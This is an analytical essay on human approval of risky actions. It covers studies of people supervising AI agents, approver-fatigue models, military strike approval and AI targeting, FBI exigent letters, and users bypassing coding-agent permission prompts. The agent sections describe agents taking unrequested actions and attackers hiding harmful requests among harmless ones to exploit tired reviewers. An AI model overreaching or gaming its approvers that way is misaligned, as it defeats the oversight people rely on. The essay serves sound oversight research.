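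People can also do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was traveling. People who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

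This isn't a replication. The participants answered 18 prompts in a couple of minutes and saw a bad request more than a third of the time, so they had good reason to keep looking. The requests were in plain language, and some were matters of taste. A participant who approved $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it. The gap between 59.6% and 13.6% still suggests that catch rates depend heavily on what people are asked and how often they should refuse.

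In a second group, a screening model decided which actions to send to the user. It escalated all seven overreaching actions, but participants approved 46% of them. This group therefore blocked slightly fewer of them than the group that saw every action, although it answered only 10 prompts instead of 18. When a model escalates an action to a person, the protection is only as good as that person's decision. Claude Code's auto mode initially avoids this problem by blocking the action and having the agent look for another approach.

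### A model of limited attention

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, by Emre Turan, turns the limited attention described in the first section into a formula for the approver's reliability:

r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C))

Here l is the number of requests the approver has already reviewed, and r(l) is the chance that she stops a dangerous one at that point. C is her capacity, the number she can review before her attention starts to fall. The slope is how much her reliability falls with each further request, and r_min is its minimum.

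Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the floor at 0.2. With a capacity of 50, the approver catches everything for the first 50 requests. Her catch rate then falls by 2 percentage points per request, to 80% after 60 requests and to the 20% floor after 90.

The simulation applies this formula to 125 actions that an agent might take. An AI model scores how risky each one is, and every action above an escalation threshold goes to the approver, while the rest run without review. A low threshold tires her out, and a high one lets dangerous actions run unseen. The table shows the best escalation rate for three capacities:

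| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through | The same if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For a capacity of 50, the best policy escalates 90 of the 125 actions. Escalating all 125 would leave some dangerous actions until late in the queue, when the approver is paying little attention, and would raise the share of dangerous actions that get through from 22% to 39%. An attacker could also hide a harmful request among many harmless ones to make it more likely to pass.

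This is a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan chose the shape of the curve and acknowledges that the result follows from it. The mix of actions is also unusual, because Turan judged that 83 of the 125 needed approval or blocking, whereas real agents mostly propose harmless actions. The exact percentages therefore don't show how many requests a real company should escalate.

Anthropic's testers provide a rough check on the curve. Their catch rate fell over the first 50 or so prompts, as the model assumes, but it started at 17% rather than 100%. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, and people stop 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 they review and 5% after that. If they review everything, they stop about 11% of the dangerous actions. If a sorting rule can pick out 50 actions that include nine-tenths of the dangerous ones, and people review only those, they stop about 15%,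 so asking less helps but most dangerous actions still get through.

Yan's experiment suggests that the number of requests isn't the only thing that matters. A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, mostly choosing "ask me". They answered about 11 prompts on average, fewer than the 18 in the group that decided everything, yet 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead, compared with 40% in the other group. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected.

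Turan proposes fitting the curve to real reviewers as the next step. A company could do this for its own approvers by placing seeded requests at different points in the working day. It could then see whether attention falls as the number of requests grows or is low from the first one.

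## Who may approve a military strike, and how fast

An escalation threshold can also determine how senior the approver must be. Armed forces use one for air strikes because generals don't have time to review every strike, just as engineers don't have time to review every command an AI agent runs. A fairly junior commander may approve a strike that is unlikely to hurt civilians, while riskier strikes go to a general, the defense secretary or the president.

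### How a planned strike gets approved

The US military puts a planned air strike through a series of checks. The main references are the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing, and an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015). In outline:

1. Intelligence analysts identify a target and collect evidence that it is military.
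2. Staff compare it with the no-strike list of hospitals, schools and other protected places. The instruction has procedures for adding places to the list, verifying them and changing their status.
3. Planners estimate the civilian harm. They work out which homes and other civilian buildings the blast could reach, and see whether a smaller bomb or a different hour would spare them. If people would still be in danger, the planners estimate how many would die or be injured.
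4. A military lawyer advises whether that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The lawyer can object, but the commander decides.
5. The commander approves the strike, refuses it, or sends it to someone more senior if the expected harm is above the commander's limit.

The Defense Department's law of war manual, which The Cipher Brief quotes, justifies the last step by saying that senior commanders can evaluate such attacks better. These commanders may have more staff and a wider view of the war, but they usually depend on the same file.

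During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians, Michael Gordon reported in The New York Times that year. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all received approval. The rule apparently stopped none of the proposed strikes, but it may still have worked as a deterrent if planners chose smaller bombs to stay below the limit. They could also have stayed below it by deliberately lowering their estimates of civilian deaths.

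The military called this number the non-combatant casualty cut-off value and removed it from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, objected that without one "you don't have the forcing mechanism" for discussing how many deaths are acceptable. The Pentagon replied that its method of estimating harm is rigorous and routinely updated. This doesn't really meet her objection, because however good the estimate is, somebody has to decide how many expected deaths are enough to involve a more senior person.

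An approval threshold based on expected civilian deaths also works only if the estimate is roughly right. If analysts have mislabeled a school as a barracks, the estimate will be close to zero, so the strike will need only the lowest level of approval.

### Targets that may disappear

Planners can study a bridge for months, but a rocket launcher on a truck may be gone in ten minutes. The military calls a strike on a fleeting target like the launcher dynamic, and one planned well in advance deliberate. Both must meet the same legal standard, but in a dynamic strike staff have to apply it while an aircraft circles overhead, sometimes with little information beyond its camera feed. The attack on the hospital in Kunduz happened under roughly these conditions.

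Commanders can save time by delegating approval to a lower level. In the campaign against the Islamic State, the head of US Central Command originally had to decide how much risk to civilians was acceptable. The coalition later let the task force commander or his deputy decide, a change its spokesman called "incremental", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*.

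### One threshold under three presidents

The United States has separate rules for strikes on suspected terrorists outside declared war zones, in countries such as Yemen and Somalia. Since 2013 the power to approve these strikes has moved down from the White House, back up, and down again.

| Rules | Who approved | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, Obama | The president, or for some targets the head of the agency proposing the strike | Clear standards and oversight |
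| 2017, Trump | Commanders, within principles set for each country | Less control from Washington |
| 2022, Biden | The president, for each person added to the target list | Closer control and better protection of civilians |
| 2025, Trump | Commanders, with less oversight from the White House | Speed and freedom for commanders |

Obama's rules required "near certainty" that the target was the right person and that no civilians would be hurt, according to the Washington Examiner's *Drone strikes require ‘near certainty’ of target ID*. The president himself made the decision when the target was American or when senior officials disagreed.

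Trump replaced these rules in 2017. Earlier that year, in a speech on Afghanistan, he had argued that "micromanagement from Washington, D.C., does not win battles". The new rules let commanders choose individual targets, including ordinary fighters, if the strike met the principles for that country. They kept "near certainty" that civilians would not be harmed as the default standard but allowed exceptions. Biden suspended the rules on taking office in 2021. His officials reviewed the country principles that year and found that several applied a weaker standard, "reasonable certainty", to civilian men, according to Charlie Savage of The New York Times. In October 2022, Biden replaced Trump's rules with his own, which exempted strikes in self-defense.

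The 2025 change is known mainly from news reports. In February 2025, CBS News reported that Pete Hegseth, the new defense secretary, had loosened the limits on strikes and commando raids and widened the range of people US forces could target. A few weeks earlier, Trump had complained that Biden had failed to act "quickly enough" against an Islamic State planner in Somalia. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) also reports a lower approval level and broader target categories, citing more than a dozen current and former national security personnel.

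The administrations worried about different errors. Trump's officials pointed to enemies who got away while Washington deliberated, and Obama's and Biden's officials pointed to civilians who might die without careful review. Both errors happen, so the choice between the rules depends partly on how often each occurs.

### What delegation does to speed and deaths

Cora Currier's *The Kill Chain* (2015), based on leaked military slides, reports that in 2011 and 2012 the president took an average of 58 days to approve a target in Yemen or Somalia. Forces then had 60 days to strike before the approval expired. Those approvals came before the 2013 rules, and no comparable figure for the later rules seems to be public. Removing the White House from the process very likely saves time, but nobody outside the government can tell how much, or how many targets escaped during the wait.

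The evidence on deaths is harder to interpret. In March 2017, a US strike on two snipers in Mosul, Iraq, killed at least 105 civilians, soon after commanders had delegated authority to approve strikes there. The delegation may not explain the deaths, because military investigators concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State fighters had placed in the building. If they were right, a general reviewing the strike might have approved it too, unless he knew about the explosives or the people sheltering inside.

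More data comes from Afghanistan, although it was a declared war zone with its own rules, which the Trump administration relaxed in 2017. Neta Crawford, in *Afghanistan's Rising Civilian Death Toll Due to Airstrikes* (2020), found that US-led air strikes killed 330% more civilians in 2019 than in 2016. Over the same period, the number of weapons that US aircraft released there rose about 455%, from 1,337 to 7,423, so civilian deaths per weapon fell by about 23%. The looser rules may have increased civilian deaths mainly by allowing many more strikes, rather than by making each one more careless, but this is uncertain because the fighting had also changed.

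The annual totals are also a poor test of the 2025 change. The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed by its operations that year, excluding strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars reports in *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) that more than 140 of them died in two strikes in Yemen, so two decisions account for over nine-tenths of the total. Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, adds that the military has not accounted for dozens of other victims.

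It is plausible that delegating strike approval saves time and that it leads to more deaths, but neither effect has been quantified. A proper test would need the approver's rank, the time the decision took and the estimated harm for every proposed strike, including those that commanders refused, and the actual harm from those carried out. The military presumably holds much of this information.

### Consent and veto

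Approval rules also have to cover what happens when nobody answers. A consent rule blocks the action until someone approves it, while a veto rule lets it go ahead unless someone objects. The two rules give different results only when the approver doesn't answer in time, for example because she is distracted or cut off.

In the terms of the earlier cost test, a veto rule costs p × H on average when nobody answers, the same as having no gate. A consent rule costs (1 − p) × G, where G is what is lost if a good action doesn't happen in time. Consent is therefore the better default when

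p × H > (1 − p) × G

In the first section's example, going ahead with an unanswered request costs $50 on average and waiting costs about $6, so the agent should wait. A ship under missile attack is in the opposite position, because most of the fast objects heading for it are probably missiles and waiting could sink it.

Burak Oktenli, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that an action that an autonomous system completes before anyone can intervene was "in practice, taken without authority". He wants the system to pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if no authorization arrives. He would put this check outside the AI model, so that an enemy who has deceived the model can't also use it to bypass the check. He would let a system collect more sensor data on its own, but require a person to authorize a strike near protected civilian buildings.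 This follows the same principle as sending riskier strikes to more senior commanders, with the machine as the lowest level of authority.

Defaulting to inaction makes sense for an attack on a building, since the building will usually still be there the next day. It is much less attractive for missile defense, where G can be very large and where armed forces have relied on veto the longest.

### The Patriot shootdowns

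Patriot is an American air defense system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps but an operator remains in the loop, according to CNAS (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security by a psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s. In automatic mode, the system can engage targets by itself unless the operator stops it.

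During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The software had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile.

In the Tornado case, the crew gave consent. A British military inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide and had learned to react quickly and trust the system. The F/A-18 case was closer to a failed veto. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer saw what appeared to be a missile and ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without an order to fire.

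The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, cautioned that it often had too little data to establish exact causes, but identified several weaknesses. The radio system that identifies friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Air defense systems did not share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operation was "largely automatic", and operators were "trained to trust the system's software".

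That design suited the heavy missile attacks its builders expected. In Iraq, the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy flights at 4,000 to 1. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be wrong. An operator who had learned to trust it in exercises full of enemy missiles would have little reason to suspect that so many were false.

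The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the actual share of wrong engagements at 18%, which matches two aircraft out of 11 engagements. With p = 2/11, consent is the better default only if shooting down an aircraft is at least 4.5 times as bad as failing to fire at a missile, which isn't obvious. A single Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in 1991, though most such missiles killed nobody. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's defense against missiles a substantial success because none of the nine missiles did any damage.

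The choice of default matters only when the operator can't decide in time. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training. The Army's researchers had also asked whether crews needed more expertise, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Crews would need both more control and more expertise, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had the power to refuse. That crew had no reason to doubt the computer and no second source they could check within a minute.

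### Lavender and the 20 seconds

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call published Yuval Abraham's *Lavender*, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described an AI system called Lavender, which rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it had marked about 37,000 men as suspected militants.

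According to these officers, the army checked a random sample of several hundred people and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. After that check, about two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining why the system had chosen each person. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

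At that pace, one person could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If a tenth of them were errors, the list would contain about 3,700 people who were not militants. Checking a target's sex can catch an error only when the person is a woman, so the officer would catch very few of the errors even without ever losing concentration.

The Israeli military denied the main claims. It said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", that its information systems are only tools for analysts, and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful. It told The Guardian that the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

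Part of this dispute is about words, since a database that ranks people could fit both descriptions. The disagreement over verification is more substantial. Six accounts from insiders are significant evidence, but they don't establish how common the 20-second reviews were, and an official rule requiring verification doesn't establish that officers followed it. Records of how long officers spent on each target and which files they opened could resolve most of this disagreement, but the military hasn't published any.

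### Should approval come earlier?

Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, argues in another Modern War Institute essay that having a human approve each action is the least reliable way to correct a machine's errors in combat. He reasons that decisions are urgent, information is poor and the approver is under stress, so her judgment is worst when a mistake can't be undone. This contradicts the common assumption that human approval of each action matters more as the stakes rise.

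Santoro illustrates this with a threat that intelligence has linked to a white van. Most white vans are harmless, so an operator has to go by clues such as the van's route or timing. Santoro reasons that engineers can build those clues into a model if they follow a pattern, and that otherwise the operator is relying on intuition distorted by fatigue and fear. Either way, someone has to decide how many missed threats to accept in exchange for fewer dead civilians. He thinks commanders should settle that in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, rather than leave it to whoever is on shift. People would still monitor the system for drift or malfunction.

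One objection is that war is too varied for a model to learn. Santoro answers that a situation too new for a model trained on extensive data is probably too new for one exhausted human as well. This is a fair point, but a person who doesn't understand a situation can still recognize that it is strange and decline to fire. A designer could give the system the same option, but only if the system can tell when a situation is unfamiliar.

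The argument also depends on the operator knowing no more than the system. That was largely true of the 20-second reviews and the Patriot crews, but better design can sometimes fix this. If the crew's screen had shown the Tornado's flight plan, a minute might have been enough.

Moving approval earlier doesn't remove the risk of a bad approval. If Abraham's sources are right, senior officers made the most important decisions about Lavender in advance. They accepted a 10% error rate and set limits on how many civilians a strike could kill, which the sources put at 15 or 20 for a junior militant. This was much like the advance calibration Santoro recommends, and it produced a very permissive rule that applied to thousands of people. A limit set in advance deserves far more scrutiny than any single case, because a mistake in it repeats every time the system acts.

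Santoro's argument is persuasive for decisions that people have only seconds to make. For most strikes on buildings, and most actions by a company's AI agents, there is time both to set a limit in advance and to check the individual case. For example, an agent can issue refunds up to a fixed limit, while a person who has an hour to decide chooses whether to delete a database.

### The US rules on autonomous weapons

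Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban them or require a person to approve each attack, though people commonly believe it does.

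Much of the approval comes early, because senior officials have to review most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. The policy exempts some weapons, including systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attacks under an operator's supervision. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need. During use, a weapon has to stay within its intended limits of time and area. If it can't, it has to stop or get an operator's input.

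Oktenli, writing after June 2026, still treats the human judgment requirement as current policy. He complains that it comes without a mechanism to guarantee that anyone exercises judgment before a weapon acts. The policies around the directive have been changing. The department now has a strategy to speed up its adoption of AI, and in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told it to develop standard ways of assessing AI models and to set up senior oversight of advanced systems.

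A program that only recommends targets generally falls outside the directive, because it doesn't fire anything. It therefore doesn't have to pass the review that the directive requires for weapons. But officers who accept its recommendations in 20 seconds may exercise as little human judgment as they would with a weapon that the directive covers.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Senator Tim Kaine wrote in a letter to Hegseth that it killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children (Kaine, 2026). The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The school shared a block with buildings that Iran's Revolutionary Guards navy used, and its site had once been part of the navy's base.

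Analysts had apparently not updated the target file with the change. Kaine's letter cites public reporting that one analyst questioned it as early as 2019, yet the site kept passing revalidation as a military target. In July, CNN's Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that databases had contained warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. His unnamed sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", to supply targets quickly at the start of the war.

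If this is right, a warning reached people with the authority to stop the strike, whereas at Kunduz the decisive fact never reached the crew. Sending the decision to more senior people would have achieved little, because they were already ignoring the warning. Raising the approval level helps when a junior officer is too eager or knows too little, but not when the pressure for speed comes from the top.

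Cuts to the staff who protect civilians may have contributed to the strike. Wes Bryant, a former head of civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that officials knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that work to update it stopped after Hegseth reduced the office. A Central Command spokesman disputed reports that only one person there worked on civilian harm. The Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW’s Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026), as quoted in The Intercept (2026), found that parts of the department had ended funding for the program's data platform and lost or reassigned many of its staff. This supports Bryant's account of the cuts, but doesn't establish that they caused the strike.

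AI's role in the school strike is disputed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the military used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data and supports decisions, to pick priority targets in Iran. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans for the strike. In September, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's review also cited overreliance on AI. The accounts may be compatible, since people could have left the file out of date and software could have sped it through to approval.

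None of this is a published official finding on how the military vetted its targets. The Department of War Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury Lead Inspector General Report to the United States Congress* (2026) covers the cost of the war, American losses and diplomacy, but has no chapter on targeting or civilian harm. Lawmakers told CNN that an officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigation of the strike in April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Pentagon officials planned in October to withhold the investigation until after the November elections.

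Even without the findings, we can say that a stricter gate would have held a target with an outdated file until someone had looked at a recent image, instead of showing a warning that a hurried commander could dismiss. Commanders would then have needed a way to override the gate in a real emergency, but almost everything looks like an emergency on the first day of a war.

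## Emergency exceptions and other ways around approval

An emergency exception lets someone act first and get approval afterwards. Suppose a kidnapper phones a family at 3 a.m., and an FBI agent needs four people's approval before a phone company may hand over the call records. The victim could die during the wait. Most FBI agents wouldn't wait, and few bosses would punish them. If the rules have no exception for such a case, everyone in the office learns that people can break the rules for a good enough reason, even though nobody has defined which reasons are good enough.

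An emergency exception is lawful when the emergency is the kind the rule describes. People stretch an exception when they use it for cases it wasn't meant to cover. An informal bypass is a shortcut that no rule allows, but people take it because it works and nobody stops them.

### The FBI's exigent letters

In a terrorism investigation, the FBI can demand call records with a national security letter, which needs no judge's order. The records show who called whom and when, but not what they said. In the early 2000s, four people had to approve each letter: the agent's supervisor, a deputy head of the field office, the office's chief lawyer, and the head of the office, who signed it. The law also had an emergency exception that let a phone company release records voluntarily if it reasonably believed that somebody was in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

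*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Use of Exigent Letters* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2010) found that the FBI's Communications Analysis Unit sent three phone companies at least 722 "exigent letters" between March 2003 and November 2006. Nearly all contained the same two sentences, which cited "exigent circumstances" and claimed that the FBI had already submitted subpoenas to the U.S. Attorney's Office. In most cases nobody had requested a subpoena, and many of the letters did not concern an emergency.

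The form for exigent letters came from the investigation of the September 11 attacks. A phone company had placed an analyst in the FBI's New York office. Federal prosecutors also worked there and could quickly issue grand jury subpoenas for the records, but they later moved out. In November 2002 a supervisor signed the first exigent letter as a "placeholder", to get records at once and send a subpoena later, and the New York office did send the subpoenas. The letters seem to have replaced a fast approval process that the office had lost.

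Several New York supervisors then helped set up the new unit at headquarters, and one of the phone company's analysts later joined them. The unit copied the letter almost word for word, but its follow-up paperwork was usually a national security letter rather than a subpoena. It sent 70 exigent letters in 2003 and 323 in 2004.

### Everyone thought a lawyer had approved it

Glenn Rogers, who headed the unit until late 2004, said the phone company's analyst had told him that lawyers for the company and the government had approved the letters. He never asked which government lawyers. A supervisor who signed 115 letters got the same assurance from the analyst, and then from Rogers. Another, who signed 139, assumed that the phone companies' lawyers had approved them. Three others said they had raised concerns with Rogers, who told them to keep using the letters, but Rogers did not recall this.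 The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General could not determine who had drafted or approved the original New York letter.

The phone companies' employees trusted the FBI in turn. An analyst from one company said, "it wasn't my place to police the police." An employee of another company refused the first exigent letter he saw, on his second day in the unit, but his supervisor told him to accept the letters and make sure the legal paperwork followed. He said he received details of the case less than a quarter of the time.

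The letters also took almost no effort to produce. One phone company analyst set up a desktop icon that generated a letter for FBI staff to sign, and staff often signed after they had the records. Nobody had to write down the reason for a request or keep a copy of the letter. In a 2004 FBI training video, a supervisor who already has some records asks a field agent for a national security letter "to cover the books".

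Eventually FBI staff often skipped even the exigent letter. Fine (2010) told Congress in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* that the unit had requested records on at least 3,500 phone numbers by email, by phone, in person or on sticky notes. In a "sneak peek", a phone company employee described the records to FBI staff or let them look at the records on screen. One senior official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room".

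The FBI later argued that the emergency exception had covered the exigent letters. The inspector general rejected this argument, partly because the unit's senior officials and FBI lawyers said they hadn't relied on that exception at the time. When investigators asked Rogers whether "exigent" meant a threat to someone's life, he said it meant fast-moving events that needed immediate attention. The letters were therefore an informal way around approval, though they looked like a lawful exception.

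### Paperwork after the fact

The unit fell behind on the legal paperwork it had promised. FBI lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004 but didn't stop them, and later helped issue national security letters for records the FBI already had. About three years after the practice began, they had the unit reword the letters but approved their continued use. In 2006, after the inspector general's staff had started asking questions, the FBI issued 11 "blanket" national security letters to cover past requests. The law didn't allow retroactive letters. None of the 11 disclosed that the FBI already had the records, in some cases for more than three years.

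Such late approval is a poor filter because the records are in the database whatever the approver decides. The approver also has a reason to agree, since approving clears part of the backlog and refusing creates a violation that someone has to report.

Most of the requests might have passed the normal process. The FBI's own review concluded that nearly all of the phone numbers were relevant to national security investigations, and the FBI deleted the records for just under a fifth of them. But the FBI also used an exigent letter to seek the call records of reporters at The Washington Post and The New York Times, a request that required the attorney general's approval. The agent on the case said he had never told anyone there was an emergency. The records stayed in an FBI database for more than three years.

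In October 2006 one phone company began stamping the letters with the legal definition of an emergency, and FBI staff had to initial the stamp before they got any records. The last letter investigators found is from the following month. The stamp can't be the only reason the letters stopped, because it covered only one company and the inspector general's inquiry was already under way. It was still a clever change, because signers now had to initial a specific claim about danger to life.

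The FBI banned the letters in March 2007, when the inspector general published his first findings. It also trained its staff and moved the phone companies' employees out of its offices. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Use of National Security Letters* (2014) found that compliance had improved substantially, and attributed most of the improvement to new software that routes each request through legal and supervisory review. A few FBI staff said that agents had switched to other investigative tools where they could, because of the added scrutiny.

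### Self-defense strikes in Syria

The US military has a faster approval process for defensive air strikes than for the deliberate ones described earlier. US Africa Command reserves defensive strikes for cases where American or designated partner forces are in imminent danger. The regional command can typically authorize them without asking Washington, according to CBS News. The exception is sensible because soldiers under fire can't wait days for analysts to study a target.

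The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021) reported that Task Force 9, a secret American unit that ran ground operations in Syria, had come to rely on this exception. By late 2018, the unit claimed self-defense for about 80% of the air strikes it called in. The rules covered anyone showing "hostile intent", which could sometimes include driving a car miles from friendly forces.

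The 80% figure does not prove abuse. The unit's soldiers were usually well behind the front lines, but the exception also covered the Syrian allies they supported, who were doing the fighting. A second Times investigation, about the strike cell known as Talon Anvil, provides more direct evidence. Stars and Stripes (2021) summarizes officials' claims that the cell improperly used the self-defense justification on many missions, even when the targets were far from any fighting. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, said the rate of civilian casualties was ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan. Several current and former senior special operations officers denied any widespread carelessness.

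The best-known case is a strike near the town of Baghuz on March 18, 2019. The Times reported that a high-definition drone camera showed a crowd of women and children and only two or three armed men. The task force relied on a drone with a poorer camera and, according to Central Command, did not know that the better one was overhead. The task force logged the strike as self-defense. An Air Force lawyer reported a possible war crime and was concerned that the unit was adding details to the log to justify the strike. The unit that had ordered the strike made the only immediate assessment and found the strike lawful.

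After the Times published its findings, the defense secretary appointed General Michael Garrett to review the strike. U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident* (2022) concludes that Islamic State fighters were counterattacking and that America's Syrian allies had asked for help. It finds that the ground commander acted within the rules and repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were present, although some of his information was wrong. Garrett found missed deadlines and poor reporting, but no evidence of a cover-up. The Pentagon counted 52 enemy fighters and four civilians killed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action*. A few months earlier, Central Command had counted 16 fighters and four civilians, and said it couldn't tell whether the other 60 dead were civilians.

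Human Rights Watch (2022) objected that the reviewers appeared to have relied on the same incomplete information as the people who carried out the strike. Garrett says he also examined information that the commander didn't have. The review covered only one strike, so it doesn't settle whether the unit invoked self-defense too often. If Garrett is right that the Baghuz strike was within the rules, better enforcement would not have prevented it, and the military would have to narrow the exception to prevent similar strikes.

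Garrett also denied that the military's process for investigating civilian casualties has an inherent conflict of interest. That is hard to accept, because the unit that ordered the strike makes the first assessment. If the unit finds that it wasn't acting in self-defense, it has to admit that it skipped the required review.

### Exceptions that stay rare

Some exceptions have much tighter terms. In an emergency, the US attorney general can authorize foreign intelligence surveillance before a judge approves it. The attorney general must tell a judge at the time, and the government must apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance ends and the government generally can't use what it collected. In Britain, a minister can issue an urgent interception warrant without waiting for a judicial commissioner. The commissioner must then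 approve or refuse the warrant by the end of the third working day after it is issued. A refusal cancels the warrant, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy the material.

The FBI has a similar exception for the batch searches of intercepted messages described earlier. Between March 2022 and May 2025, staff ran 243 batches with approval and three emergency batches without it, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. Emergencies made up about 1% of the total. The low number can't show whether anyone decided against running a search in a real emergency.

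| Exception or shortcut | Who invokes it | Time limit | Who checks it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exigent letters | Mostly supervisors in the unit | None in practice | Usually nobody |
| Self-defense strikes by the Syria task force | The commander on the ground | None | At Baghuz, first the unit itself |
| Emergency US surveillance | The attorney general | Seven days to apply | A judge |
| Urgent British interception warrant | A minister | Third working day | A senior judge |
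| Emergency FBI batch search | The person searching | Covers one batch | Justice Department lawyers |

A simple model shows why the later check matters so much. Let a be the effort of getting normal approval and e the effort of using the exception. Let r be the chance that someone reviews the use, and s the cost to the user if the reviewer finds no real emergency. Someone without an emergency will save effort by claiming one when

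e + r × s < a

Suppose normal approval takes two hours and an exigent letter takes five minutes. If nobody checks, a false claim of emergency saves the user 115 minutes every time. If someone checks every use, a false claim stops saving time once the user has to spend about two hours answering for it, perhaps explaining it to a lawyer. If someone checks only one use in 50, the penalty for being caught has to equal about 96 hours of the user's time to cancel the savings.

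An agency could also discourage false claims by making the exception take more work to use, which raises e. But that slows down people with real emergencies just as much, while a later check mainly burdens people whose claims were false. This assumes that reviewers can tell false claims from real ones and don't punish honest mistakes. Otherwise people may hesitate to use the exception when they need it, as FBI staff reportedly came to avoid proper searches.

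Review works only if the reviewer knows who used the exception and why. Under the FBI's rules for searches about Americans, users who skip prior approval because of a threat to life still have to write down the facts that justify the search. In the first year, the Justice Department's reviewers found three searches in which the user cited such a threat without giving enough facts.

An exception also needs an expiry date, so that a shortcut meant for one emergency doesn't become routine. Finally, the agency should publish how often people use it. Use may rise because people are abusing the exception or because normal approval is too slow, and managers need to find out which. The FBI could have noticed such a rise in 2004, when the number of exigent letters more than quadrupled, but it wasn't tracking them.

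### Bypassing approvals in coding agents

Many users of AI agents skip approval much more broadly than an emergency exception would allow. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, which has almost no approval prompts. About 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Almost half of people who use Claude Code in the terminal had written at least one standing rule that allows shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allow any command that starts Python or Node, so the agent can run almost any program it writes.

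These are mostly settings that the product offers, so using them isn't disobedience. But they lack most of the safeguards that keep emergency exceptions rare. The user doesn't have to give a reason, the permission usually has no expiry date, and often nobody reviews what the agent did with it.

The figures predate August 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default. Auto mode's screening model can now check actions that users had stopped checking themselves. Auto mode also ignores allow rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, though those rules apply again when the user leaves the mode. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because approval fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing permission checks entirely.

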